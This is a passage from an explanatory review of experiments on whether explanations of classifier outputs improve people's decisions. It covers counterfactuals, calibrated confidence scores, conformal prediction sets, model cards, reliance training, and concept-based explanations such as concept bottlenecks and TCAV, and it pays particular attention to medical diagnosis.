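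A counterfactual can also explain the confidence score. Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, looked for small changes that would raise or lower the score without changing the answer. For example, a model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a service worker earns less than $50,000. If the same person were a manager, the prediction would be the same but the confidence would fall to 30.1%. (Confidence here is the gap between the probabilities of the two classes.)

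They ran two experiments, one on predicting people's incomes and one on predicting which employees would leave a company. Each split 90 American crowdworkers equally into three groups, which saw no explanation, a table of altered cases, or a graph of how the model's confidence changed. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reports the same two experiments and adds an analysis of participants' comments, so the two papers count as one body of evidence.

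Participants had to pick which of three people the model would be most confident about. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and saying they didn't have enough information scored zero. In both experiments, participants who saw either kind of counterfactual scored significantly higher than those who saw no explanation, and they trusted the model more.

This test favored participants who saw an explanation. They might have to say which of three occupations would give the highest confidence, just after seeing the confidence for those occupations in someone else's case. Participants without an explanation had little information to use. The comments suggest that many participants looked up the answer without learning a general rule. One saw a table in which a daily pay rate of 400 gave the highest confidence that an employee would leave. When choosing among employees paid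 200, 201 and 247, this participant picked 247 because it was closest to 400. But in this model, lower pay always meant higher confidence that the employee would leave, so the right answer was 200.

Le and colleagues leave it to later work to find out whether such explanations improve decisions, which higher trust alone can't show.

### Judging the case

Experts have tried counterfactuals on a task closer to their work. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays*, two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 positive predictions, half of which were false alarms. They rated each prediction twice, once with three gradient-based heatmaps and once with a counterfactual video made by Latent Shift and a heatmap of the changes. Their confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 points higher with the video than with the gradient-based heatmaps, on a five-point scale (p = 0.01). Their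 confidence in false alarms, which a helpful explanation should lower, was also 0.04 points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The video did better on a few kinds of finding. When the classifier reported a mass, the radiologists' confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false alarms. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin, for a mass. The video showed the port shrinking, which made the mistake clear. A counterfactual should help in this way, but masses gave the best result of the six findings, and only two radiologists took part. They rated the classifier's answers rather than making diagnoses, and they never saw an answer without an explanation.

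Most new methods don't get even this much testing. Only 7% of papers that propose a way to generate counterfactuals include any evaluation with users, according to a 2023 count cited by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*. Their own experiment measured decisions and had the right comparison group. They asked 236 people online to estimate house prices from a description of the house and an AI's predicted price. A control group saw nothing more, and the other three groups also saw one of the following:

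- scores for how much each feature of the house mattered
- a single counterfactual, such as a floor area that would have raised the predicted price above some threshold
- an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values that would have done so

People shown interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than the control group. People shown single counterfactuals, the usual kind (p = 0.079), or importance scores (p = 0.163) did not. The differences between the three kinds of explanation weren't statistically significant, although Röber and colleagues call the intervals superior. The estimated benefit of single counterfactuals was about three quarters that of intervals, so a larger study might find that both help.

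It isn't clear that people with intervals judged the houses better. In a later part of the experiment, participants could let the AI set the price or set it themselves. The interval group chose the AI more often than the control group, and in all groups people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. If the intervals simply persuaded people to stay closer to the AI's price in the main task, that alone would have reduced their errors. The main analysis doesn't separate houses that the AI priced well from those it priced badly, so we can't tell whether the intervals helped anyone spot a bad price.

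The explanations also had no detectable effect once participants could no longer see them. When participants saw only the description of a house, no group did better than another at estimating its true price or at guessing what the AI would predict. This casts doubt on the idea that counterfactuals teach people how a model works. In the studies by Le and colleagues and by Mertes and colleagues, participants could see the explanation when they answered.

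Estimating house prices is also very different from reading X-rays, so doctors may not respond to counterfactuals in the same way.

### Contesting a decision

Wachter and colleagues wanted to help the person affected by a decision, rather than the doctor, to understand it, contest it or get a better result next time. Suppose a bank has recorded an applicant's income as £30,000 when she earns £46,000. The counterfactual shows her that her income made the difference, so she knows which record to check. The bank can confirm that the error mattered by rerunning its software with the right figure. She doesn't need to understand the model or judge whether its answer was sensible.

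A counterfactual can also reveal possible discrimination. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals for black students changed their exam scores and also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But the counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, even though the same network made their predictions. So an applicant whose only counterfactual mentions income can't conclude that race played no part. A lender could even choose a counterfactual that avoids an embarrassing variable. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would make it harder to hide such a variable, though their main reason is to give people more than one way to get a better result.

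None of these experiments asked anyone to challenge a decision, so the case for using counterfactuals to contest decisions rests on this reasoning. The experiments best support a limited kind of understanding, in which people predict a model's behaviour better while they can see the explanation. There is much less evidence that counterfactuals help people judge a case correctly, and a doctor has little reason yet to expect better diagnoses from an altered X-ray than from the classifier's answer alone.

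## Does it help to say how reliable the classifier is?

A doctor may not need to know how a classifier reached its answer if she knows how often such answers are right. The number in "pneumonia, 0.82" seems to give her this, but people use the word "confidence" for three different things:

- A confidence score is a number attached to one case, like the 0.82.
- A confidence interval is a range around an estimate. If a classifier diagnoses 80 of 100 test X-rays correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 71% to 87%. With 800 out of 1,000, it narrows to about 77% to 82%. The interval shows how precisely the test measured the classifier's accuracy, not how likely this patient is to have pneumonia.
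- A prediction set is a list of classes, such as "pneumonia or heart failure". Software builds these lists so that they contain the true class at a chosen rate, for example 90% of the time.

### When does 0.82 mean 82%?

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the share of its answers that are right. For example, if it gives 100 X-rays a score of about 0.8 each and about 80 of those answers are right, its scores are calibrated in that range. If only 65 are right, the classifier is overconfident.

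Calibration isn't enough to make a score useful. If 30% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, a program that outputs 0.30 for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a doctor tell which patients have it.

Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. A network computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Nothing in the conversion makes these numbers match how often the network is right, even though they look like probabilities. A common repair, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant before converting them. For example, raw scores of 2 and 0 convert to 0.88 and 0.12, but dividing them by 2 first gives 0.73 and 0.27. Developers choose the constant that makes the converted scores fit a set of labelled cases. The order of the classes stays the same, so the classifier gives the same answers with different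 confidence.

The repaired scores are reliable only for patients like those in the labelled set. Suppose half of those patients had pneumonia, including 82% of those who scored 0.82. In a clinic where only 10% of patients have pneumonia, about 34% of those with the same score would have it, even if sick lungs look the same in both places and so do healthy ones. Before the X-ray, the odds of pneumonia are 1:1 in the labelled set and 1:9 in the clinic. The odds for a patient who scores 0.82 are therefore also nine times lower in the clinic, about 0.5:1 instead of 4.6:1.

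Unfamiliar images cause a different problem. If a classifier was trained to recognize only pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), its three probabilities add up to 1 even for a patient with a collapsed lung. One of them could easily be 0.82, and the doctor would have no sign that the right diagnosis wasn't among the options.

### Do people make better decisions with a score?

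In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, made a prediction, and then decided whether to keep it or use the AI's. The researchers told half the participants how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people, after checking that these scores were well calibrated.

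People with the score followed the AI more selectively. When the AI's confidence was above 80%, they switched to its prediction more often than people without the score, who switched about equally often at every level of confidence.

But the score didn't significantly improve the accuracy of their final predictions. People were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and they were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. People also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI, so someone who rejected a low-confidence prediction usually had no better prediction to replace it with. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already. A low score may be more useful to a doctor, who can order another test.

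Nine more people saw a chart of Shapley values, which showed how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction. They followed the AI about equally often however confident it was, as did people who saw only the prediction. The researchers had thought that people might notice when no fact stood out and trust the AI less. The chart group's accuracy didn't improve either, but each group compared had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

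*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports two newer experiments with prediction-only groups. In one, 100 people each solved ten visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. In the other, 80 people each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. Both experiments used groups of 20, and the AI was right on six of the ten items in each.

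On the puzzles, people without the AI were right 24.6% of the time, while the groups with AI support scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. People who saw the AI's probability for every option scored highest, but the differences between the supported groups weren't statistically significant. On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities scored 47.0%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. Those who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's mistakes (35.0% vs. 27.5%) but accepted fewer of its right answers (55.0% vs. 62.5%). If these differences aren't due to chance, the probabilities made people more sceptical without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

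Participants in the puzzle experiment could have made better use of the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated afterwards that accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and used the participant's answer otherwise. This rule would have accepted 95% of the AI's correct answers, while the participants accepted only 76%. Nguyen and colleagues also found that a simple cutoff outperformed people who saw the same scores in a task with dog breeds.

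These results don't rule out a benefit for specialists. In the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, doctors diagnosed skin lesions better with class probabilities than on their own. Explaining the score, as Le and colleagues did with counterfactuals, doesn't show whether the score is calibrated.

### Building a prediction set

A low score warns the doctor that the answer may be wrong, but it doesn't tell her what else to consider. A prediction set does. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, and its simplest common form, split conformal prediction, works like this for a target of 80%:

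1. Set aside some X-rays with confirmed diagnoses that the classifier didn't train on. We use nine here to keep the arithmetic short, but a real system would need many more.
2. For each one, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A high result means that the classifier thought the true diagnosis unlikely. Suppose the nine results, in order, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55 and 0.70.
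3. Add one to the number of X-rays, multiply by the target and round up. Here, 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth result, 0.55.
4. For a new patient, list every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

If the new patient's probabilities are 0.48 for pneumonia, 0.46 for heart failure and 0.06 for COPD, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. If they are 0.82, 0.12 and 0.06, it contains only pneumonia. If they are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, no class reaches 0.45 and the set is empty. Developers can avoid empty sets by always including the most likely class.

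To see why the method works, suppose we knew the new patient's diagnosis and could calculate her result too. If she comes from the same population as the other nine patients, her result is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the lowest eight, and in that case the set contains her true diagnosis. This is true even if the classifier is uncalibrated or inaccurate, although a poor classifier produces larger sets.

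The 80% is an average over all cases, so the rate can be lower for some kinds of patient. Suppose a hospital has 900 patients with ordinary X-rays and 100 with unusual ones. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 85% of the first group and 35% of the second, that makes 765 + 35 = 800 patients out of 1,000. The hospital has met its target, but a doctor who applies the 80% figure to an unusual X-ray will greatly overestimate how often the set is right. The guarantee also fails if new patients differ from the patients whose X-rays were used to set the cutoff.

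A set is also harder to act on than a calibrated probability, at least in theory. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a set is "underdefined". Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. A doctor with a calibrated probability should then treat whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 20%. If a patient's probabilities are 0.60 for heart failure, 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.10 for COPD, the set with the 0.45 cutoff contains only heart failure. A doctor who sees the set without the probabilities might not treat for pneumonia, even though its probability is above 20%.

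### Do people make better decisions with a set?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested conformal sets on 450 people recruited online. Participants named objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in Wikipedia sentences. A third had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

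On all three tasks, people shown conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people shown three answers. On the Reddit comments, for example, they scored 59.1% compared with 55.4%. They also did better than people without help. The sets helped most when they contained only one answer.

A set with one answer is the same as a prediction, though, and the experiment had no group that saw only the model's top answer. Such a group might have done as well as the people who saw sets. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was more accurate than the people who saw sets. On the Reddit comments, it was right 67.2% of the time.

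The wording of the sets may also have misled people. The screen for one Reddit comment read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by three emotions. But 92% was the average over all comments, and the probability could have been lower for difficult comments that produced long lists.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, did include people who saw a single answer. They divided 600 online participants into four groups. One group saw no AI advice, and the others saw one answer with its score, ten answers with their scores, or a prediction set without scores. Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 classes. Four of the photographs were ordinary, and the researchers had distorted the other 12 with blur, snow or frost to make them unlike the classifier's training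 data.

Over all 16 photographs, people given sets were right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for people given one answer and 41% for people given no advice. The difference between sets and single answers was small on average but varied widely between kinds of image. An image counted as hard if the classifier gave the true class a probability below roughly one half.

| Images, with average set size | One answer | Ten answers | Prediction set |
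|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets (8 classes) | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy (17 classes) | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets (30 classes) | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets (91 classes) | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The third row shows that a confident-looking answer can mislead people on unfamiliar images. The classifier's top answer was wrong for every image in this group, and people who saw it did worse than people without advice, who scored 23.6%. People who saw sets did much better than either group. But on the images with the longest sets, they were no more accurate than people without advice (52.2%), so a list of 91 classes seems not to have helped.

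Sets did worse than single answers on the easy distorted images, where the classifier's top answer was always right and a longer list only gave people more chances to choose wrongly. Nobody can sort new images into easy and hard this way, because that requires knowing the true class, but the length of the set is a rough substitute. An interface could show a single answer when the set is short, several when it is longer, and no advice when it is very long.

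The overall advantage of sets would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose images so that half were hard and three quarters were distorted. Among ordinary photographs not selected this way, more than half of the sets contained at most one class. The sets in the experiment also contained the true class for 90% of the hard distorted images, even though the guarantee no longer applied to them. The researchers note that with other selections of images the rate was usually nearer 80%, against a target of 95%.

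In both experiments, people could choose an answer outside the set. According to Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez suggested that people do better when software makes them choose from the set. This restriction prevents some mistakes, but it also stops people from choosing the right answer when the set doesn't contain it, which would be dangerous for a patient with an unusual disease.

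### The classifier's track record

An overall accuracy figure, like a guarantee that holds on average, can hide weaknesses on particular classes. Cresswell and colleagues' object classifier was right 83% of the time overall but much less often on bandages and batteries. On those classes, its prediction sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 to report such differences. A model card is a short document that gives a model's intended uses, the data used to test it and its accuracy for different groups. Suppose a card gives an accuracy of 95% on 800 X-rays taken in the radiology department and 70% on 200 taken at the bedside with a portable machine. The overall accuracy is 90%, but a doctor looking at a bedside X-ray should expect 70%. These figures are less certain for small groups. If the test included only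 20 bedside X-rays and the classifier was right on 14, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 48% to 85%.

The doctor also has to remember the card when she sees a bedside X-ray. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested a more direct approach, showing a warning only on the cases it applies to. The 225 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked for fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw the predictions of an AI that they were told was 90% accurate, and 25 saw the same predictions along with descriptions of the AI's known failures. Ten of the 30 cases were of two types on which the AI did much worse than usual, and the people who got descriptions saw a note on each of these ten giving the AI's accuracy on that type.

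The descriptions could improve accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes on cases with a warning, and they followed the AI more on cases without one. The second effect is useful because the lack of a warning suggests that the AI is safer to follow. The descriptions did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, so a survey of these opinions alone would not have shown the benefit.

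The benefit varied between tasks. A warning is redundant if people can already see that the AI is wrong, and it doesn't help much if they can't work out the right answer, which is harder when choosing among many bird species than in a yes/no task.

Cabrera and colleagues' design also favoured the descriptions. A third of the cases came from the weak groups, which would be unusual in practice, and the developers had to know about the failures already. Cabrera and colleagues say developers might leave known failures unfixed because fixing them can take a lot of new training data, and fixing one sometimes causes others.

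### Teaching people when to rely on it

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used software to find the weak groups and then taught people about them before they started work. Their method needs records of how people do the task alone and when they choose to follow the AI. It represents each case as a list of numbers and looks for clusters of similar cases where people would make fewer mistakes if they followed the AI more, or less. A language model then describes each cluster in words. The software looks for cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model uses them to correct it. The resulting rule might be "ignore the AI on photographs taken at night in the rain".

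People trained in the rules were 5.2% more accurate at detecting traffic lights in noisy road images than people who weren't. The training had no effect on multiple-choice questions from a wide range of subjects. Showing people recommendations about when to follow the AI, without the training, made them less accurate on those questions. Everyone in these experiments also saw a card with the average performance of people and of the AI, so the gain on traffic lights was in addition to any effect of that information.

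Giving people the rules may work better than asking them to infer the rules from examples. In an earlier study by the same group, participants saw examples from each cluster and had to describe the pattern themselves. Only half described it accurately, and they later performed significantly better than the others. This could be because a correct description helps, or because people who are good at finding patterns are also good at the task.

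This kind of training could suit hospitals. *Do as AI say*, a study of how doctors respond to advice on X-rays, suggests using a library of selected test cases to show new users where a system does well and badly, but leaves open what such training should look like in practice.

### Can doctors learn it from experience?

Without training, a doctor might still learn when to trust a classifier by seeing what happens to her patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 doctors recruited online. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to how patients responded. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

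In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, so it was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
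|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Drug works: rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Drug is useless: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Drug is useless: rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The doctors didn't learn that the labels were wrong, and in the second experiment they also didn't notice that the drug did nothing. In the first experiment, their attitudes to AI made no detectable difference to how often they gave the drug.

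The doctors' decisions made the evidence harder to interpret. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. The first group would do better, as the label predicted, but only because the doctors treated more of its patients. To discover the mistake, a doctor would have to compare only the treated patients in the two groups.

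In the second experiment, about 21 patients in each group would recover whatever the doctor did, so the labels did not affect the totals. But she would see about 16 "highly sensitive" patients take the drug and recover, compared with about 8 of the others, and these successes are easy to remember. To learn that the drug was useless, she also had to count the patients who recovered without it, and she left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

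These experiments don't show whether the doctors trusted the labels because they came from an AI. Neither experiment included labels from another source, and Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in members of the public when the labels weren't attributed to an AI. The doctors knew nothing about the disease beyond what the experiment told them, and as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, it may have been reasonable to defer to a system that appeared to have passed its tests. Deference is easier to justify in the doctors' treatment of patients than in their final ratings, which they could have based on the recoveries they had seen.

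The income experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy gives some further evidence that feedback isn't enough. Participants learned the right answer after every case, including 20 practice cases, but those who didn't see the confidence score never became noticeably more willing to follow the AI when it was more reliable.

A hospital doctor gets less feedback than this. She may learn a patient's confirmed diagnosis weeks later or not at all, and she is more likely to order further tests when she already doubts the classifier. A hospital that wants her to know how often the classifier is right about bedside X-rays should check a random sample of the classifier's answers and tell her how many were right.

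## Does it help to name the features the classifier found?

Unlike a track record, a concept-based explanation shows a doctor what the classifier detected in the image in front of her. For a mole, it might list an irregular border and several colours, and the doctor can check for each by eye. How much those features influenced the diagnosis depends on how developers connect them to the model.

### Concept bottlenecks

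A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, works in two stages. One network takes the image *x* and gives each feature on a fixed list a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), *c* = *g*(*x*). A second, usually much smaller network computes the class from those values alone, *y* = *h*(*c*), so the image can affect the diagnosis only through them. To train the first network, developers need images that experts have labelled feature by feature.

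In this invented example, the second stage multiplies each of three feature values by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 2. It then converts the total *t* into a probability of melanoma, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ).

| | Weight | Detected value | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Several colours | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Scaly surface | −2 | 0.6 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
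| Constant | | | −2 | −2 |
| Total | | | 1.0 | −2.6 |
| Probability of melanoma | | | 73% | 7% |

A dermatologist sees that the border is smooth and that a hair across it probably misled the first stage. She moves the slider for "irregular border" from 0.9 to 0, the software reruns the second stage, and the probability falls from 73% to 7%. If she had instead lowered "several colours" from 0.3 to 0, the probability would have fallen only to 60% and the answer would still be melanoma. A correction changes the answer only if the model gives that feature enough weight. She can also move a slider just to see how the probability changes, which gives her a counterfactual made of features instead of pixels.

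### Testing a trained model for a feature

Most classifiers have no bottleneck. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how strongly a classifier that somebody has already trained responds to a feature:

1. Collect some images of moles with irregular borders and some random images.
2. Run them all through the classifier and record the numbers it computes at one internal layer.
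3. Find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of numbers. The direction that crosses it at a right angle, towards the irregular borders, is the concept activation vector, *v*.
4. For each of many melanoma images, calculate whether the melanoma score would rise if the internal numbers moved slightly in the direction of *v*. This is the gradient of the score with respect to those numbers, multiplied by *v*.
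5. Report the share of melanoma images for which the score would rise.

If there were only two internal numbers, *v* might be (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one image (2, −1). Their dot product is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive, so a more irregular border would raise this image's score. If the product is positive for 80 out of 100 melanoma images, the TCAV score is 0.8. Developers repeat the test with other random images to check that an arbitrary direction wouldn't score as high.

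TCAV needs far fewer labelled images than a bottleneck, but its score describes melanoma images in general. A dermatologist can't use it to find out whether the border mattered for a particular patient, and it gives her nothing to correct. It would be more useful to a developer who suspects that the classifier responds to rulers in the photographs. The result also depends on the example images. If most of the moles with irregular borders have a ruler beside them, *v* may partly represent the ruler.

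Researchers have rarely tested TCAV or concept bottlenecks with clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues found three uses of TCAV and two of concept bottlenecks in the 51 studies they reviewed. In one of the TCAV studies, five gastroenterologists found concept-based explanations more clinically relevant than gradient-based ones, but their preference doesn't show that the explanations helped them use the classifier's output.

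### Seventy-six dermatologists

The best evidence on decisions comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 magnified skin images, eight of melanomas and eight of harmless moles, with the classifier's diagnosis on the screen. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images again, this time with an explanation as well. The explanation named the characteristic that the classifier had detected with the most confidence and outlined the region where the classifier had found it.

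Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). That is about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The size of the gain did not vary with experience.

These specialists gained something over the prediction alone, unlike the neurosurgeons and geneticists who saw heatmaps. Everyone saw the prediction-only version first, though, so some of the gain may come from practice. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but a dermatologist could get used to the task or the classifier without remembering the images. Showing half the participants the explanations first would have controlled for this.

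The explanation combined a name with an outline, so the study can't show which of them helped. The outline alone might have been enough, since annotations on brain scans also helped doctors use correct advice.

The gain probably didn't come from catching the classifier's mistakes. In the 753 diagnoses covered by the eye-tracking analysis, dermatologists agreed with the classifier 644 times without explanations and 658 times with them. If they had mainly become better at rejecting wrong answers, agreement would have fallen. This is only a rough check, because the accuracy figures cover more diagnoses than the eye-tracking analysis.

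The eye-tracking also recorded how often dermatologists' eyes paused on the screen. With the prediction alone, they averaged 14.2 pauses when they agreed with the classifier and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Each pause lasted about 0.3 seconds, so the explanations added less than a second of looking when dermatologists agreed with the classifier. Chanda and colleagues suggest that people examine a case more deeply when they disagree with the classifier, but a difficult mole could cause both the disagreement and the extra looking.

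An earlier study by the same group, published in 2024, found a smaller gain that wasn't statistically significant. In that study, dermatologists saw every characteristic the classifier detected, including doubtful ones, and also had to rate their confidence and trust. Chanda and colleagues think the amount of information may have confused the dermatologists. The newer classifier was also more accurate.

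### When users correct the features

The dermatologists couldn't change the features. Koh and colleagues showed that a bottleneck's accuracy improves when software replaces wrong feature values with the true ones. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could produce the same improvement using sliders like those in the example above.

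In the first of two experiments, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. All the doctors saw its diagnosis, the detected features and the sliders, and half also saw heatmaps. Doctors with heatmaps got 81.7% of their diagnoses right, compared with 75% for those without, a difference of four diagnoses out of 60. A one-tailed test, which considers only whether heatmaps help, gave a p-value of 0.09. A test that also allowed for harm would roughly double it. Every doctor saw the features, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the features improved diagnoses.

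Seven of the 12 doctors used the sliders. They made 93 changes, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. The changes generally made the feature values more accurate, but mostly not the diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model gave weight to different features from the ones the doctors cared about. This is a problem for correction in general, because fixing the feature a doctor considers most important can have little effect on the model's output.

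The second experiment was larger, with 104 people, and had a prediction-only condition. The participants, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack, a card game in which players try to get close to 21 without going over. The model identified features of the cards on the table, such as the total of the player's hand, and then recommended a move. Some people used an accurate model and others used a less accurate one. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide.

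| What people saw | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Recommended move and features | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Across both models, people who saw the features chose significantly better moves (p = 0.042, again one-tailed). But a feature such as "your hand totals 16" saves the player from adding up the cards, and the best move follows almost directly from a few such facts. Players might have gained as much from a program that added up their cards without recommending anything. A dermatologist who is told that a lesion has an irregular border still has much more to decide than the card player does.

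Being able to correct the features didn't significantly improve people's moves. Of the 52 people given sliders for this, 23 used them, and with the accurate model those 23 did no better than the people who left the sliders alone. But they agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they had changed a feature, compared with 77.1% of the other moves. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections can make people trust a model too much, since agreement rose without a matching rise in accuracy.

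The sign is weaker than it looks because of how agreement was counted. A person who adjusted the sliders could see several recommendations for the same turn, and choosing any of them counted as agreeing. If we count only the model's original recommendation, the figures are 76.7% and 77.1%. There is still a danger that a player who adjusts the features until the model recommends the move he already had in mind may feel that it has confirmed his choice, when he produced the recommendation himself.

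Doctors, by contrast, agreed with the model's original diagnosis on about 82% of the images where they changed nothing and about 66% of those where they moved a slider. The model was right on 70%, so Furby and colleagues suggest that using the sliders brought doctors' trust closer to the model's actual accuracy. But doctors chose when to use the sliders, probably on images where they already doubted the diagnosis.

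### Ultrasound and prostate scans

Clinicians seem to find named features useful in their ordinary work. In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a modified concept bottleneck for ultrasound scans that measure an unborn baby's growth, and tested it with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians judged explanations about anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75% of cases. This feedback is easy to act on, because someone who learns that a landmark is missing can move the probe and try again while the patient is still there. But the 75% figure measures how useful clinicians thought the explanations were, and Ud Din and colleagues don't list the study among those that measured clinicians' decisions or accuracy.

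In *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (2023), Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues trained a model to find suspicious areas, classify them and justify the classification with features from PI-RADS. Radiologists use this system to score how likely an area is to be a significant cancer, from 1 to 5. The study had only seven readers. On areas with the ambiguous score of 3, non-expert readers' confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.1 on a five-point scale with the model's help, and they read the scans 58 seconds faster. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that their accuracy also rose by 18% and their sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, by 38%.

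These are large gains, but the model also located and classified the suspicious areas, so we can't credit the improvement to the named features. Experts who checked 1,352 of the model's explanations found 80% of them accurate. The published gains don't show how the inaccurate ones affected readers' diagnoses.

Ud Din and colleagues contrast this study with two others in which radiologists rated heatmaps of prostate scans poorly and found no more lesions with them than without them. They argue that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. The comparison gives this some support, but the studies differed in design, and each had ten readers or fewer.

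### Labels, missing features and hidden information

Labelling features takes a lot of work. Furby and colleagues' skin model used 22 features and 2,574 training images, which means more than 56,000 judgements about whether a feature is present. Chanda and colleagues' earlier model learned only from images that dermatologists had annotated in this way, and it didn't diagnose new images well enough. They gave the new version separate outputs for the diagnosis and the characteristics so it could also learn diagnoses from images without annotations. Its accuracy improved, but as they describe it, the model no longer has to base its diagnosis on the named characteristics, so a dermatologist reading the explanation can't be sure that the characteristic led to the diagnosis.

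A strict bottleneck has the opposite weakness, since it can't use a feature that isn't on its list. Furby and colleagues used a collection of skin images labelled for 48 features, and they dropped the 26 that appeared in fewer than 50 images. A rare feature may be what distinguishes an unusual cancer, but the doctor has no slider for it and can only overrule the answer. A longer list would leave out less but take longer to read. Furby and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people preferred to see no more than 32 features.

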